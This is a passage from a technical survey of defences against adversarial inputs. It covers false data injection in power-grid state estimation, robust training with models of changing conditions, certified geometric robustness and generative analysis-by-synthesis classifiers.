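The attack requires falsifying few meters, because each unknown affects only nearby meters. On a standard simulated grid with 300 buses (the nodes where lines meet) and 1,122 meters, falsifying 10 was usually enough to give one chosen unknown a chosen false value.

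A consistency check cannot detect a false input that satisfies the model. Making the model more accurate doesn't change this. $H$ in the example is exact, but the law rules out only one of the three directions in which the readings can vary, so the attacker can still use the other two. Similarly, a stickered stop sign passes a check on camera geometry because the stickers don't violate that geometry.

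The attack is harder in practice than in theory. Liu and colleagues note that the attacker needs the grid's current configuration, which is normally available only in control centres, and access to meters that are often inside guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice something odd. And the proof covers only the linear model, which becomes inaccurate on large grids.

### Which meters to protect

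In the junction example, protecting any two meters is enough to expose tampering with the third. If the first two are safe, the third reading must equal their sum. If the first and third are safe, the second must equal the third minus the first. Protecting only one meter isn't enough. If only the first is safe, the attacker can add (0, 1, 1) to the readings without breaking the sum, and if only the third is safe, the attacker can add (1, −1, 0).

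*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* showed that protecting a basic set of a power grid's measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect false data injection attacks. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) extended the result to whichever part of the grid's state the operator cares about most. A set of protected meters defends those quantities if and only if the operator could work them out from the protected meters alone. Defending the whole state takes as many protected meters as there are unknowns, which can mean several hundred.

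Finding the cheapest set of sensors to protect for part of a grid is computationally hard. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) recounts that early studies tried all combinations. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) offered a faster greedy method, and another for placing secure sensors of a newer type. Bi and Zhang's approximation gives answers close to the best possible and takes seconds on the 300-bus grid, where an exact method may take days.

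All this assumes that a protected meter stays protected. *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation* (Deng, Xiao and Lu, 2015) calls that a very strong assumption, and instead treats each meter's safety as depending on how much the operator spends on it. Even partial protection can help a detector that takes it into account. In simulations in *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023), using the locations of secured sensors raised the chance of detection by up to 30% at the same false-alarm rate.

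The operator also can't tell from an alarm which reading to distrust. With (2, 3, 7), all three meters miss the best fit by the same amount, so the residuals don't single out the third. Deka, Baldick and Vishwanath (2015), in *Data Attacks on Power Grids*, showed that attackers can exploit this by setting off the alarm so that the software discards genuine readings. Their attack works even on some grids that are protected against undetectable attacks. A defence therefore also needs a safe response to an alarm.

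### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who doesn't know $H$ exactly will violate the law slightly, and the violation grows with the attack, which limits how large an attack can be without being detected. Suppose the attacker at the junction wrongly believes that the third reading should rise by 2.2 rather than 2, and adds (1, 1, 2.2). The residual is about 0.12, below the threshold of 0.2, so the attack will usually pass. An attack ten times as large, (10, 10, 22), leaves a residual of 1.15 and sets off the alarm.

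In *Data Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, Pan, Teixeira and colleagues (2017) used a simulated 14-bus grid to measure how errors in an attacker's model affect detection. The attacker knew the wiring exactly but misjudged the electrical properties of the lines by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, larger errors made detection more likely. In one comparison, an attacker with a perfect model and control of 10 meters could do more damage at the same risk of detection than one who controlled 11 meters but misjudged the line properties by up to 20%.

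Pan and colleagues conclude that operators should guard the grid model closely, and perhaps plant a false one for attackers to steal. But the model is a poor secret by the cryptographic rule that Carlini and colleagues apply to defences, because an operator can't replace the power lines if it leaks. Margossian, Sayed and colleagues (2019) also showed, in *Partial grid false data injection attacks against state estimation*, that knowing only one section of a grid can be enough for an undetectable attack.

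An attacker can also learn the model from the grid's readings. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks*, argue that if attacker and defender both learn the grid's structure from the same recorded readings, the defender has little advantage. Their detector gives the defender an advantage by using the operator's map of the wiring. The differences in voltage angle around any closed loop of lines must add up to zero, so each loop provides a separate check. The method doesn't need precise line properties, and it detected attacks on simulated grids of 14 to 118 buses.

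The attack in those simulations is less convincing than the argument. As Li and colleagues describe it, the attack enlarges the part of the readings that a learned model fails to reproduce. At the junction, that would mean adding a multiple of (−1, −1, 1), which is exactly what the ordinary residual test measures. A later paper by the same team, *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (2026), gives a firmer result for the linear model. To construct every undetectable attack, an attacker needs to know only the grid's loops and the relative properties of the lines in them.

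Secrecy can delay attackers and limit what they get away with, but a protected meter is a better foundation for a defence.

### Speed and upkeep

The full equations for alternating current describe a grid better than the linear model does, but solving them takes much more computing and, as Liu and colleagues note, doesn't always produce an answer. Engineers therefore often use the linear model, accepting a larger model error in exchange for speed. Other applications have tighter deadlines. A car at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres during a one-second check, so the check may confirm an obstacle too late.

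Checking an answer can take much less computation than finding one. Finding the state of a grid requires solving all the equations together, but testing a proposed state only requires substituting its values into the equations and checking whether the two sides of each agree.

A model can also go out of date, because grids change with daily maintenance and unexpected failures. Suppose a crew connects a new line that brings a flow of 1 into the junction, and nobody updates $H$. Untampered readings become (2, 3, 6), the residual is 0.58, and the alarm sounds until somebody corrects the model or raises the threshold. Raising the threshold is quicker, but it lets every future attacker alter the readings more without setting off the alarm. Li and colleagues report that even grid operators may lack accurate models, because equipment changes, other companies own parts of the system and updates are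 infrequent.

A defender can test whether the domain model has drifted by running the check on readings known to be genuine and counting the alarms. A sudden rise in alarms suggests that it has. The defender learns little about attacks this way. To test the check against attacks, someone has to try building false readings that fit the model.

### Which domains have usable laws

Circuits are close to ideal for this kind of defence. Charge is conserved in every grid under every load, and the only errors come from meter noise and the engineers' simplifications. Mechanics is nearly as good. A car on ordinary tyres can lose only about 1 metre per second of speed in a tenth of a second, so a sensor that reports a loss of 10 metres per second is almost certainly wrong. Ray geometry gives an object's distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return. The laws of hearing come from tests on listeners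 and vary from person to person, but they specify in decibels how loud a sound must be at each pitch for people to notice it.

There is no comparable specification of what makes an image a picture of a cat. Zoologists can define cats well enough by ancestry and anatomy, but a photograph records neither directly. A list of visible parts doesn't work well either, because a cat asleep in a ball hides its legs and tail, while a plush toy has all of them. Harmful sentences are even harder to define, because whether a sentence is harmful can depend on who is asking and why. For example, a warning never to mix two cleaning products also tells the reader how to make a poisonous gas.

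Without a scientific law, a defender has no prediction to compare the input with and no measured error from which to set a threshold. The defender can estimate both from examples, but the check is then learned.

Good scientific laws may still cover part of an image problem, since optics and perspective apply to a photograph of a cat as much as to one of a road sign.

### Fragile networks in fields with good laws

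A neural network doesn't become robust just because it works on a problem that physics describes well. In *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) attacked networks in five scientific fields with the fast gradient sign method and compared the damage with that from random noise of the same size.

| Field | What the network does | Size of change | Result of the attack |
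|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Forecasts 20 atmospheric variables | about 5% | False wind patterns and larger errors, which random noise did not cause |
| Chemistry | Computes energy and forces in methane | about 1% | Severe errors, worse than with random noise |
| Aerodynamics | Computes air pressure on a wing section | 3% | Error almost always above 10%, up to 20% (random noise: generally below 10%) |
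| Nuclear matter | Computes pressure from temperature | 0.005 or 0.01 | Usually larger errors than with random noise |
| Wireless | Picks the best of 16 antenna beams for a phone | about 5% | Data rate fell from 2.2 to 1.6 megabits per second |

The wing network is the most relevant to domain models. It learned without example solutions, by adjusting its weights until its output satisfied the equations of air flow at sampled points. Even though it was trained directly on the physics, the network learned only an approximation of the equations and was still fragile. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such training makes errors small at the sampled points but leaves larger ones in between.

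Conventional solvers use the equations directly, but they handle one wing shape and one flight condition at a time. After 18.8 hours of training, the network covers a range of both, so engineers who need speed have a reason to use this learned substitute instead of the domain model.

The experiments vary in quality. For methane, the team recalculated the true energy and forces after every change using a quantum-mechanical program. The domain model therefore supplies the right answer for each changed input, which pixel limits can't do. They report no such recalculation for the wing, so part of that error may be a real difference in pressure between the old and new points. In the weather test, they altered the initial data and also the forecast at every step, which would be hard for a real attacker. They call this fragility "completely unseen in classical methods", but they didn't run the same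 attack on a conventional weather model, and the atmosphere itself amplifies small differences.

However, the attack takes only a single step, and stronger attacks would probably do more damage. The published version of the study, *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (2026), adds that failure patterns differ between fields. A test designed for images may therefore miss failures in a forecast.

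### Borrowing an idea from chemistry

Chemists who design drugs use statistical models to predict a compound's biological activity from its structure, but they have tested only a tiny fraction of all possible compounds. Each model therefore has an applicability domain, the range of compounds for which chemists consider its predictions reliable, and they reject predictions outside it.

Chang, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Usage of Applicability Domain*, saw a parallel with adversarial examples, which also push a classifier into regions where its answers are unreliable. They built a detector called BAARD, and the later version in *BAARD* (2023) gives each input three scores:

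- *Applicability.* The program compares every feature of the input with the average for the class that the classifier has chosen, measured in standard deviations, and keeps the largest deviation.
- *Reliability.* It measures how far the input lies from its nearest neighbours among the training examples of that class.
- *Decidability.* It finds the nearest training examples of any class and checks whether the classifier's confidence on the input is out of line with its confidence on them.

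A small statistical model, fitted to genuine and attacked examples, then combines the scores into a decision.

None of this contains any chemistry. Even in drug design, the usual ways of defining an applicability domain rely on ranges, distances and densities in the training data. An explicit chemical rule would be, for example, that carbon in ordinary organic molecules forms four bonds, which lets a program reject an impossible compound without having seen any examples. Chang and colleagues describe BAARD as data-driven. It takes from science the idea that a model should have a boundary, but the data determine where that boundary lies.

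This makes BAARD easy to apply to almost any classifier, but its coverage depends on the training data. At a 5% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10, it caught 96% to 100% of inputs altered by strong versions of one gradient attack, but only 16% to 35% of those altered by weak versions. The weak versions still fooled the classifier at least 95% of the time. On a small medical data set, it caught 22% of weak attacks and 8% of strong attacks on one type of classifier.

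BAARD also does poorly at tying the input to something the attacker can't influence. For images, it measures distances using features that the classifier computes, so altering an image can change both the classifier's answer and the evidence used to check it. BAARD's inventors tried an adaptive attack that moves an altered image closer to a genuine training example, and report that it got past individual stages but not all of them together. They tested only one setting of the balance between fooling the classifier and resembling the genuine example. BAARD needs an independent test before anyone relies on it, given what Tramèr and colleagues found about inventors' own adaptive attacks.

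## Can training use a model of how conditions change an input?

A defender can also use a domain model during training to produce extra pictures of the same scene from other angles, in other light or in snow. Nobody has to label these pictures, because changing the conditions doesn't change the correct label, such as "stop sign".

### Searching over weather instead of pixels

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, turned this idea into a general training method. Their model of variation, $G(x, d)$, gives the picture $x$ under conditions $d$, where $d$ is a short list of settings, such as the amount of snow or the strength of the light. Training minimises the average of $\max_{d \in D} L(\theta, G(x,d), y)$, the loss under the worst settings in an expected range $D$. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case $G(x,d) = x + d$, with a separate setting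 for every number in the picture. Snow changes the picture far more than any usual pixel limit allows, but a model needs far fewer settings to describe the change. For road signs stored as 12,288 numbers (64 by 64 pixels, three colours), Robey and colleagues used eight settings.

They offer three algorithms, which differ in how they choose the conditions for each batch of training pictures:

- *Model-based robust training* draws random settings for every picture in the batch, runs the pictures through $G$ and adds up the loss. It does this $k$ times and trains on the draw with the highest total.
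- *Model-based adversarial training* runs $k$ steps of projected gradient descent on the settings instead of the pixels. This requires a $G$ with usable gradients.
- *Model-based data augmentation* doesn't look for bad conditions at all. It draws $k$ random settings for each picture and trains on all the results.

All three also train on the unaltered pictures.

The random search in robust training finds conditions that are barely worse than random ones, because the published pseudocode picks one draw for the whole batch rather than the worst setting for each picture. Suppose the settings make each picture's loss vary with a standard deviation of $s$. Picking the worst of ten settings for each picture would raise the average loss by about $1.54s$. But the average loss over a batch of 64 pictures has a standard deviation of only $s/8$, so the worst of ten draws raises it by about $0.19s$.

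### Results on signs, photographs and digits

CURE-TSR is a collection of road-sign pictures graded from 0 (clear) to 5 (a blizzard, in the case of snow). Robey and colleagues learned $G$ from unlabelled pictures at levels 0 and 2, and used robust training with $k = 10$ on labelled pictures from level 0. They compared the result with ordinary training and with adversarial training against pixel changes, both of which also used labelled pictures from level 2. The table gives accuracy at level 5, which none of the classifiers was trained on.

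| Condition | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Model-based robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

For snow, the gain over ordinary training was only 1.5 points at level 3 but nearly 10 at level 5.

The method also helped on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with computer-generated corruptions. Here the team learned $G$ from ten classes, then trained and tested the classifier on fifty others. Data augmentation with $G$ raised accuracy from 26.9% to 53.0% under changed brightness, from 16.3% to 36.0% under frost and from 8.7% to 24.6% under fog.

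The rival method AugMix, which mixes standard alterations into the training pictures, did better on fog, with 29.1%. But it scored 1.1% or less on snow, contrast and brightness. Random guessing among fifty classes would score 2%, so something probably went wrong in those runs. Those results are poor evidence that a learned $G$ beats easier ways of varying the training pictures.

A $G$ learned on one data set can work on another. Training with a $G$ that changes the background of handwritten digits from blue to red raised accuracy on Japanese characters from 47.9% to 89.1%. Training with a $G$ that changes brightness, learned from German road signs, raised accuracy on dark CURE-TSR pictures from 47.6% to 73.0%. Gains were smaller on overexposed signs, which Robey (2024) tested with the same brightness model in a doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Random sampling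 gave about 66% accuracy, the same as ordinary training, while the gradient search reached 72.8%.

When defenders have no pictures that show two changes at once, they can also chain a model of each change, as in $G_1(G_2(x, d), d)$. On SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs, Robey and colleagues tested pictures that were both brighter and lower in contrast than the training pictures. Chaining raised accuracy from 13.6% to 49.9%.

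### Variety helped more than the worst case

Searching harder for the worst conditions often didn't help, even though the objective is defined by them. In the thesis, robust training with a single random draw, which involves no search, generally did better than with the worst of ten. In a test on SVHN in the 2020 paper, more draws helped slightly, raising accuracy from 81.2% with one to 83.2% with twenty. In the same test, taking five gradient steps instead of one lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 75.6%.

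The gradient search can do worse than ordinary training. When Robey trained on bright house numbers and tested on dark ones, ordinary training scored 33.3%, robust training with one draw 68.2% and the gradient search 19.3%. Robey suggests that the gradient search stays too close to each training picture to find varied conditions. It may also find settings at which $G$ produces a bad picture, so the classifier trains on images that no longer show the labeled digit. But on German road signs with changed contrast, the gradient search did best.

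It hardly matters for weather whether the benefit comes from variety or from a search for the worst case, but it matters against an attacker, who can choose the conditions. Robey and colleagues measured accuracy on fixed sets of test pictures and did not search $D$ for the settings that fool each classifier. Their figures therefore measure robustness to natural change, not robust accuracy in the sense used for adversarial examples. Someone who can adjust the lighting around a sign might reduce accuracy much more than an average night does, even without leaving the range of $G$.

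### A formula or a network

Robey and colleagues call their method model-based no matter where $G$ comes from, but few of their experiments use a $G$ that someone could write down and check without seeing training data.

One experiment with a known $G$ uses the handwritten digits of MNIST, which are white on black. $G$ replaces every pixel with a brightness of 12 or less (out of 255) with a chosen colour. Anyone reading this rule can see that it changes the background and leaves the bright strokes alone. In the thesis, training with this $G$ raised accuracy on randomly coloured backgrounds to almost 99%, compared with 88% at best for ordinary training. Of the twelve experiments in the thesis's main comparison, only this one and one that erases part of the picture use a known $G$.

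In the other ten, $G$ is an image-translation network called MUNIT. It learns from two sets of unlabelled pictures, such as signs in sunshine and signs in snow, which need not show the same signs. One part of MUNIT encodes a picture as its content plus a few numbers that describe the conditions, and another part redraws the picture from both. Changing the numbers before redrawing can make a sign pictured in sunshine appear in snow. During training, a separate network is trained to distinguish the redrawn pictures from real snowy ones, which pushes MUNIT towards realistic results.

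The settings of such a $G$ have no units. In the 2020 experiments, each runs from −1 to 1, a range the researchers chose and say isn't fundamental. A road authority can tell a defender how far signs tilt, but not which value of the fourth setting corresponds to five centimetres of snow.

Robey and colleagues acknowledge that a learned $G$ may not produce pictures that reflect real conditions, and they call for research on when it does. They saved copies of one $G$ at different stages of its training. An early copy produced only noise, and the classifier trained with it did about as well as one with ordinary training. Later copies gave better classifiers.

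Some of these networks also seem unnecessary. Removing the colour from a picture takes one weighted sum per pixel, and changing the contrast takes one multiplication. The snow and fog in ImageNet-C are generated by code, so MUNIT was trained to imitate an existing program. That is a reasonable way to prepare for real weather, but comparing MUNIT with the program itself would have shown how much the imitation loses.

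A renderer, a program that computes a picture from a three-dimensional scene and its lights, could serve as a stated $G$ for changes that have no short formula. Its settings would be in metres and degrees. If the renderer is differentiable, the gradient search could use it directly. Robey mentions earlier work with differentiable renderers, but that work used them to create adversarial examples. Someone also has to build the scenes, and the classifier won't be trained on anything the scenes leave out, such as rust or moss on a sign.

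### Learning from pairs of pictures

In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) also train a network to model how conditions change a picture, but they use pairs that show the same scene before and after the change. For lighting, they use scenes photographed under several lights. Pairs are harder to collect than two sets of unrelated pictures, but with them the network doesn't have to separate differences in the scene from differences in the conditions.

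Their network is a conditional variational autoencoder. An encoder sees both pictures and compresses the difference into a short code $z$. A decoder $g$ then tries to redraw the second picture from the first one and $z$. Training penalises errors in the redrawn picture, and also penalises codes that stray from a bell-shaped distribution, so that most real changes end up near its centre. The defender then discards the encoder and defines the perturbation set of a new picture $x$ as everything that the decoder can draw from codes within a fixed distance of the centre:

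$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon \,\}$$

Wong and Kolter propose judging such a set by two criteria. First, for each real altered picture, there should be at least one code that reproduces it closely. Second, randomly chosen codes should be reasonably likely to produce real changes. They prove that an autoencoder trained well enough meets both criteria.

The first measure isn't enough on its own, because a set that contains every possible picture would pass it perfectly while also containing pictures of other things. The likelihood measure helps exclude such a set, because random draws from the set would almost never look like real changes. But neither measure shows whether a change alters the right answer.

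Wong and Kolter also tried the method on rotated, shifted and slanted digits, where geometry already gives the exact set of possible changes. Even the best codes left an approximation error of 0.11, so a defender who has the formula should use it. They intended this only as a test of the method, which is meant for changes that nobody can easily write down.

They trained classifiers and image-segmentation networks on the learned sets and obtained certificates of robustness, including to changes in lighting. Each certificate covers images that the decoder can generate, so it applies to real lighting only to the extent that the decoder reproduces that lighting accurately.

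### Proving that no angle fools the classifier

With an explicit model of how a condition changes an input, a certificate can cover the change itself. Even for rotation, which has only one setting, testing a few hundred angles is not enough, because the classifier could still fail between two of them. DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, covers the angles in between too. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA explain how DeepG works and present a faster version, Super-DeepG. They want to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

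To compute a pixel of the rotated picture, the program turns the pixel's position back by the angle $\theta$. This usually lands between four pixels of the original, and the program blends their values according to distance. As $\theta$ changes, the pixel's brightness $p(\theta)$ follows a curve with many bends. DeepG encloses the curve between two straight lines:

$$\underline{a}\,\theta + \underline{b} \;\le\; p(\theta) \;\le\; \overline{a}\,\theta + \overline{b}$$

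Suppose a picture turns by between 0 and 4 degrees, and a dark stroke passes over one of its pixels. DeepG finds the lower line in three steps:

1. It computes the brightness at a few sample angles, say 0.8 at 0°, 0.6 at 2° and 0.7 at 4°. It then looks for a line that stays below these samples and is as close to them as possible on average. A flat line at 0.6 is one solution.
2. It works out from the rotation formula how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change. Suppose the answer is at most 0.2 per degree.
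3. It splits the range into pieces, here four pieces of 1° each, and computes the brightness at every midpoint. Suppose the lowest value is 0.5, at 2.5°. No angle is more than half a degree from the midpoint of its piece, so the brightness can't fall below 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 anywhere. DeepG lowers the line to 0.4.

If the true minimum is 0.45 at 2.75°, the three samples missed it, but the final line is still below it. With forty pieces, the line would only have to drop to 0.44. DeepG repeatedly halves the piece with the lowest bound, while Super-DeepG uses equal pieces and checks them all at once on a graphics processor.

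Together, the two lines for each pixel enclose all the rotated pictures, along with many pictures that aren't rotations of the original. A verifier carries these bounds through the network layer by layer and computes the lowest score that the right class could get and the highest score that any other class could get. If the right class's lowest score is higher, the classifier is correct at every angle in the range. Otherwise, the classifier may fail at some angle, or the bounds may be too loose to prove that it's correct.

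Straight lines fit a curve better over a short range, so the tools divide a wide range into intervals and certify each one separately. For rotations of up to 30° either way, Super-DeepG certified 86% of MNIST digits with 6° intervals and 98% with 1° intervals. The table compares Super-DeepG with DeepG in three tests where both certified the same share of pictures.

| Pictures and change | Correct without a change | Certified | Time per picture, DeepG | Time per picture, Super-DeepG |
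|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.4 s |
| MNIST, shift up to 1 pixel each way | 99% | 98% | 461 s | 1.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.6 s |

Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Each row also rests on only 100 test pictures.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) improves on DeepG in a different way, by enclosing each curve more tightly with bounds made of several line segments. With 6° intervals it certified 91% of the MNIST digits, five percentage points more than Super-DeepG, but took 28.3 seconds per picture. Cohen and colleagues couldn't run the older program, so they relied on its published results. For now, dividing the range into smaller intervals seems to work better than tightening the bounds within each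 interval.

These proofs are much less useful on harder pictures. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, one network trained specially for geometric changes classified 26% of unaltered pictures correctly. Super-DeepG certified 13% for rotations of up to 5°. Cohen and colleagues have so far certified only classifiers, but finding a runway requires an object detector.

### Smoothing, and cameras that move

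Randomised smoothing can also use a stated change in place of random pixel noise. Suppose it takes the most common answer over many copies of a picture, each brightened or darkened as a whole by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. If at least 90% of all such copies would come out as "stop sign", no overall brightness shift smaller than

$$0.1 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 0.128$$

can change that answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ is the point below which 90% of a standard normal distribution lies. The proof works because adding one shift to another gives a third shift (as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white), so an attacker's shift only moves the centre of the random ones.

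Rotation is harder to handle because turning a stored picture by 10° and then by 5° blends neighbouring pixels twice, which blurs it more than a single turn of 15°. A proof has to account for the extra blur. Smoothing also estimates the 90% from a sample of copies, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues don't use smoothing because they require a deterministic guarantee.

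A certificate for camera movement needs a model of the scene as well as the lens, because how far a point shifts in the picture depends on its depth. If a simple camera with focal length $f$ moves sideways by a distance $t$, a point at depth $Z$ shifts by $ft/Z$. When $f$ is 1,000 pixels, moving the camera 10 centimetres shifts a post 5 metres away by 20 pixels and a tree 50 metres away by 2. The movement may also reveal something behind the post that the original picture doesn't contain.

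The geometry is much simpler for a flat object, because its position and tilt determine the depth of every point on it. Road signs and runways are flat, so they are good candidates for such certificates. Depth doesn't matter if the camera turns without changing position.

### Attacks that the model leaves out

Each of these methods covers a particular change, so an adaptive attacker will look for another one. With eight settings, a learned $G$ can vary a road-sign picture in at most eight independent directions out of 12,288. Faint pixel noise will almost always take the picture outside that range, and so will stickers.

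Robustness to one change might still carry over to others, and attacking a classifier with changes that its training didn't include would test this directly. Robey and colleagues didn't do this to their own classifiers, but their baselines provide some evidence on whether robustness to pixel changes carries over to weather. At CURE-TSR's haze level 3, adversarial training against pixel changes scored 83.8%, compared with 55.2% for ordinary training, and almost matched the classifier trained with a model of haze. But it did worse than ordinary training in heavy rain and with severe loss of colour, and made little difference in snow.

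The comparison may be somewhat unfair to adversarial training. The thesis limited pixel changes to 0.3, nearly ten times the 8/255 that researchers usually allow on CIFAR-10, and training against such large changes can lower accuracy on everything else. Wong and Kolter, by contrast, found that adversarial training on their learned set of image corruptions also improved accuracy on corruptions outside that set, but these were ordinary corruptions, not attacks designed to fool the classifier.

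Training against one change can also make another attack easier. Suppose a classifier adds a colour score and a lettering score, each equal to 1 on a clear picture of a stop sign, and outputs "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Snow can lower the colour score by up to 1.5, and stickers can lower the lettering score by up to 1.5.

| Weight on colour | Weight on lettering | Clear | Snow | Stickers |
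|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.7 | −0.7 |

With equal weights, the classifier still gives the right answer under either change. Training against snow alone favours the weights in the second row, because they leave a much wider margin in snow, but with those weights the stickers fool the classifier. It is an open question whether training real networks against snow also makes them more vulnerable to stickers, but a test that used only snowy pictures would not detect it if it did.

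Attackers can also use geometry. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to prove that an adversarial example keeps working over a range of geometric changes. This helps an attacker fool a moving car, which sees a sign at many sizes and angles. Eykholt and colleagues, by contrast, could test their stickers on only a finite number of views.

A defender can add stickers to $G$, with settings for a sticker's position and contents and a limit on its size. A sticker of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour channels adds 768 settings for its contents and two for its position, almost a hundred times as many as the eight for weather. Random draws will rarely find a good attack among so many settings, so the defender would need the gradient search. The defender would also have to set the size limit, for instance by estimating how much of a sign someone could cover before a driver reported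 it.

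## Can a classifier work by modelling how its input arose?

A model of variation improves the training pictures, but an ordinary classifier still recognises the input. A generative classifier instead recognises an input by calculating, for each class, how probable that exact input would be if it belonged to that class.

### Bayes' rule

An ordinary classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given input $x$, directly. A generative classifier learns the reverse, $p(x \mid y)$, and obtains the label from Bayes' rule:

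$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_c p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is how common the class is.

In the textbook fish example, suppose salmon have an average lightness of 3 and sea bass 7, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two are equally common. A fish with a lightness of 4 is about 55 times more likely to be a salmon. If the sensor reports 30, Bayes' rule gives odds of $e^{100}$ to 1 in favour of sea bass, because 30 is closer to the bass average. But 30 is also 23 standard deviations from that average, so $p(x \mid y)$ is practically zero for both classes. A generative classifier can use this to reject the input, whereas an ordinary classifier computes only the probability of each class and would confidently label the fish a sea bass.

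Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) showed in *Safer Classification by Synthesis* that ordinary networks can give wrong labels with very high confidence to inputs unlike their training data. They proposed generative models as the remedy.

### Analysis by synthesis

Nobody can write down the probability of every possible picture of a 7. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, therefore learned it. They trained ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit, so that each learned to draw only its own digit from a short code $z$. To classify a picture, their program, called ABS (analysis by synthesis), finds the best imitation that each network can draw:

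1. Each network draws a digit from 8,000 random codes, and the program keeps the code with the best score.
2. Fifty steps of gradient descent adjust that code to improve the score further.
3. The program compares the ten final scores and chooses the digit with the highest.

Leaving out constants, the score of class $c$ is

$$s_c(x) = \max_z \left[ -\frac{\|G_c(z) - x\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\|z\|^2}{2} \right]$$

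where $G_c(z)$ is the drawing and $\sigma$ sets how much a mismatch counts. The first term penalises differences between the drawing and the picture, and the second penalises unusual codes.

Each autoencoder's encoder could supply the code in a single step, but Schott and colleagues use it only in training, because the encoder is a network that an attacker could fool. They also add a small constant to every class's likelihood before applying Bayes' rule. If all ten likelihoods are tiny, as with the lightness of 30, the constant outweighs them and the program reports ten roughly equal probabilities.

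The only parts of this domain model that people supplied were Bayes' rule, the list of ten classes and the decision to judge fit by pixel distance. The networks learned from examples what a 7 looks like.

### A limit on what an attacker can do

The design leads to a guarantee. Ignore the penalty on unusual codes for a moment. Let $r$ be the distance from the picture to the closest drawing by the right network, and $d$ the distance to the closest drawing by any other network. If an attacker moves the picture by a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$, $r$ can grow by at most $\epsilon$ and $d$ can shrink by at most $\epsilon$. The right network therefore still wins as long as

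$$\epsilon < \frac{d - r}{2}$$

With $r = 2$ and $d = 5$, no change smaller than 1.5 alters the answer.

The full bound, which also accounts for the penalty, averages 0.69 on MNIST with brightness running from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 for an earlier guarantee by Hein and Andriushchenko on a network of similar clean accuracy. A change of 0.69 could alter one pixel by about two-thirds of the brightness range, or all 784 pixels by about 2.5% of it each.

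This bound depends on the search, so it isn't a strict certificate. If the program misses a closer drawing by a wrong network, $d$ is too large and so is the bound. Schott and colleagues repeated the search from different random starts and got almost the same average, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the search found the closest drawings.

### Results on handwritten digits

Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each classifier and counted a picture as correctly classified only if every attack on it failed. They also tested versions of ABS and of an ordinary network that round every pixel to black or white.

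| Classifier | No attack | Every pixel by up to 0.3 | Euclidean distance up to 1.5 | Any change to up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, rounding | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS, rounding | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network, by Mądry and colleagues, had been trained against the changes in the third column. It did best there but failed completely when attackers could change a dozen pixels by any amount. ABS did well on two kinds of change without being trained on any attack.

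However, no single version of ABS did well on all three. Plain ABS almost always failed when every pixel could change by 0.3, unsurprisingly, since such a change can have a Euclidean size of $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$. Rounding solves that problem but halves the accuracy of ABS under the Euclidean limit. It also raises an ordinary network's accuracy under the per-pixel limit from 0% to 64%, so much of the gain comes from one stated fact, that ink on these digits is nearly always either black or white.

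The limit of 0.3 somewhat favours adversarial training. The median change per pixel needed to fool the network was 0.34 for adversarial training and 0.44 for ABS with rounding, so a limit of 0.35 would have reversed their order.

The smallest changes that fooled ABS often produced images that looked to a person like something halfway between two digits. Schott and colleagues also turned noise into pictures that a network classified as a digit, much as Salvatore and colleagues later did with cats. The pictures made for the ordinary and adversarially trained networks were unrecognisable, but ABS did not assign high confidence to pictures like these.

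### Attacking a search

An attacker would like the gradient of the score with respect to the picture, but this is hard to get because ABS computes the score by a long search with random starts. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give ABS an unfair advantage, so they built an attack for it called Latent Descent. The attack finds the best drawing by a network for a wrong class, moves the picture 1% of the way towards that drawing, and repeats until the classifier's answer changes. It then moves the picture back towards the original as far as it can while keeping the answer wrong.

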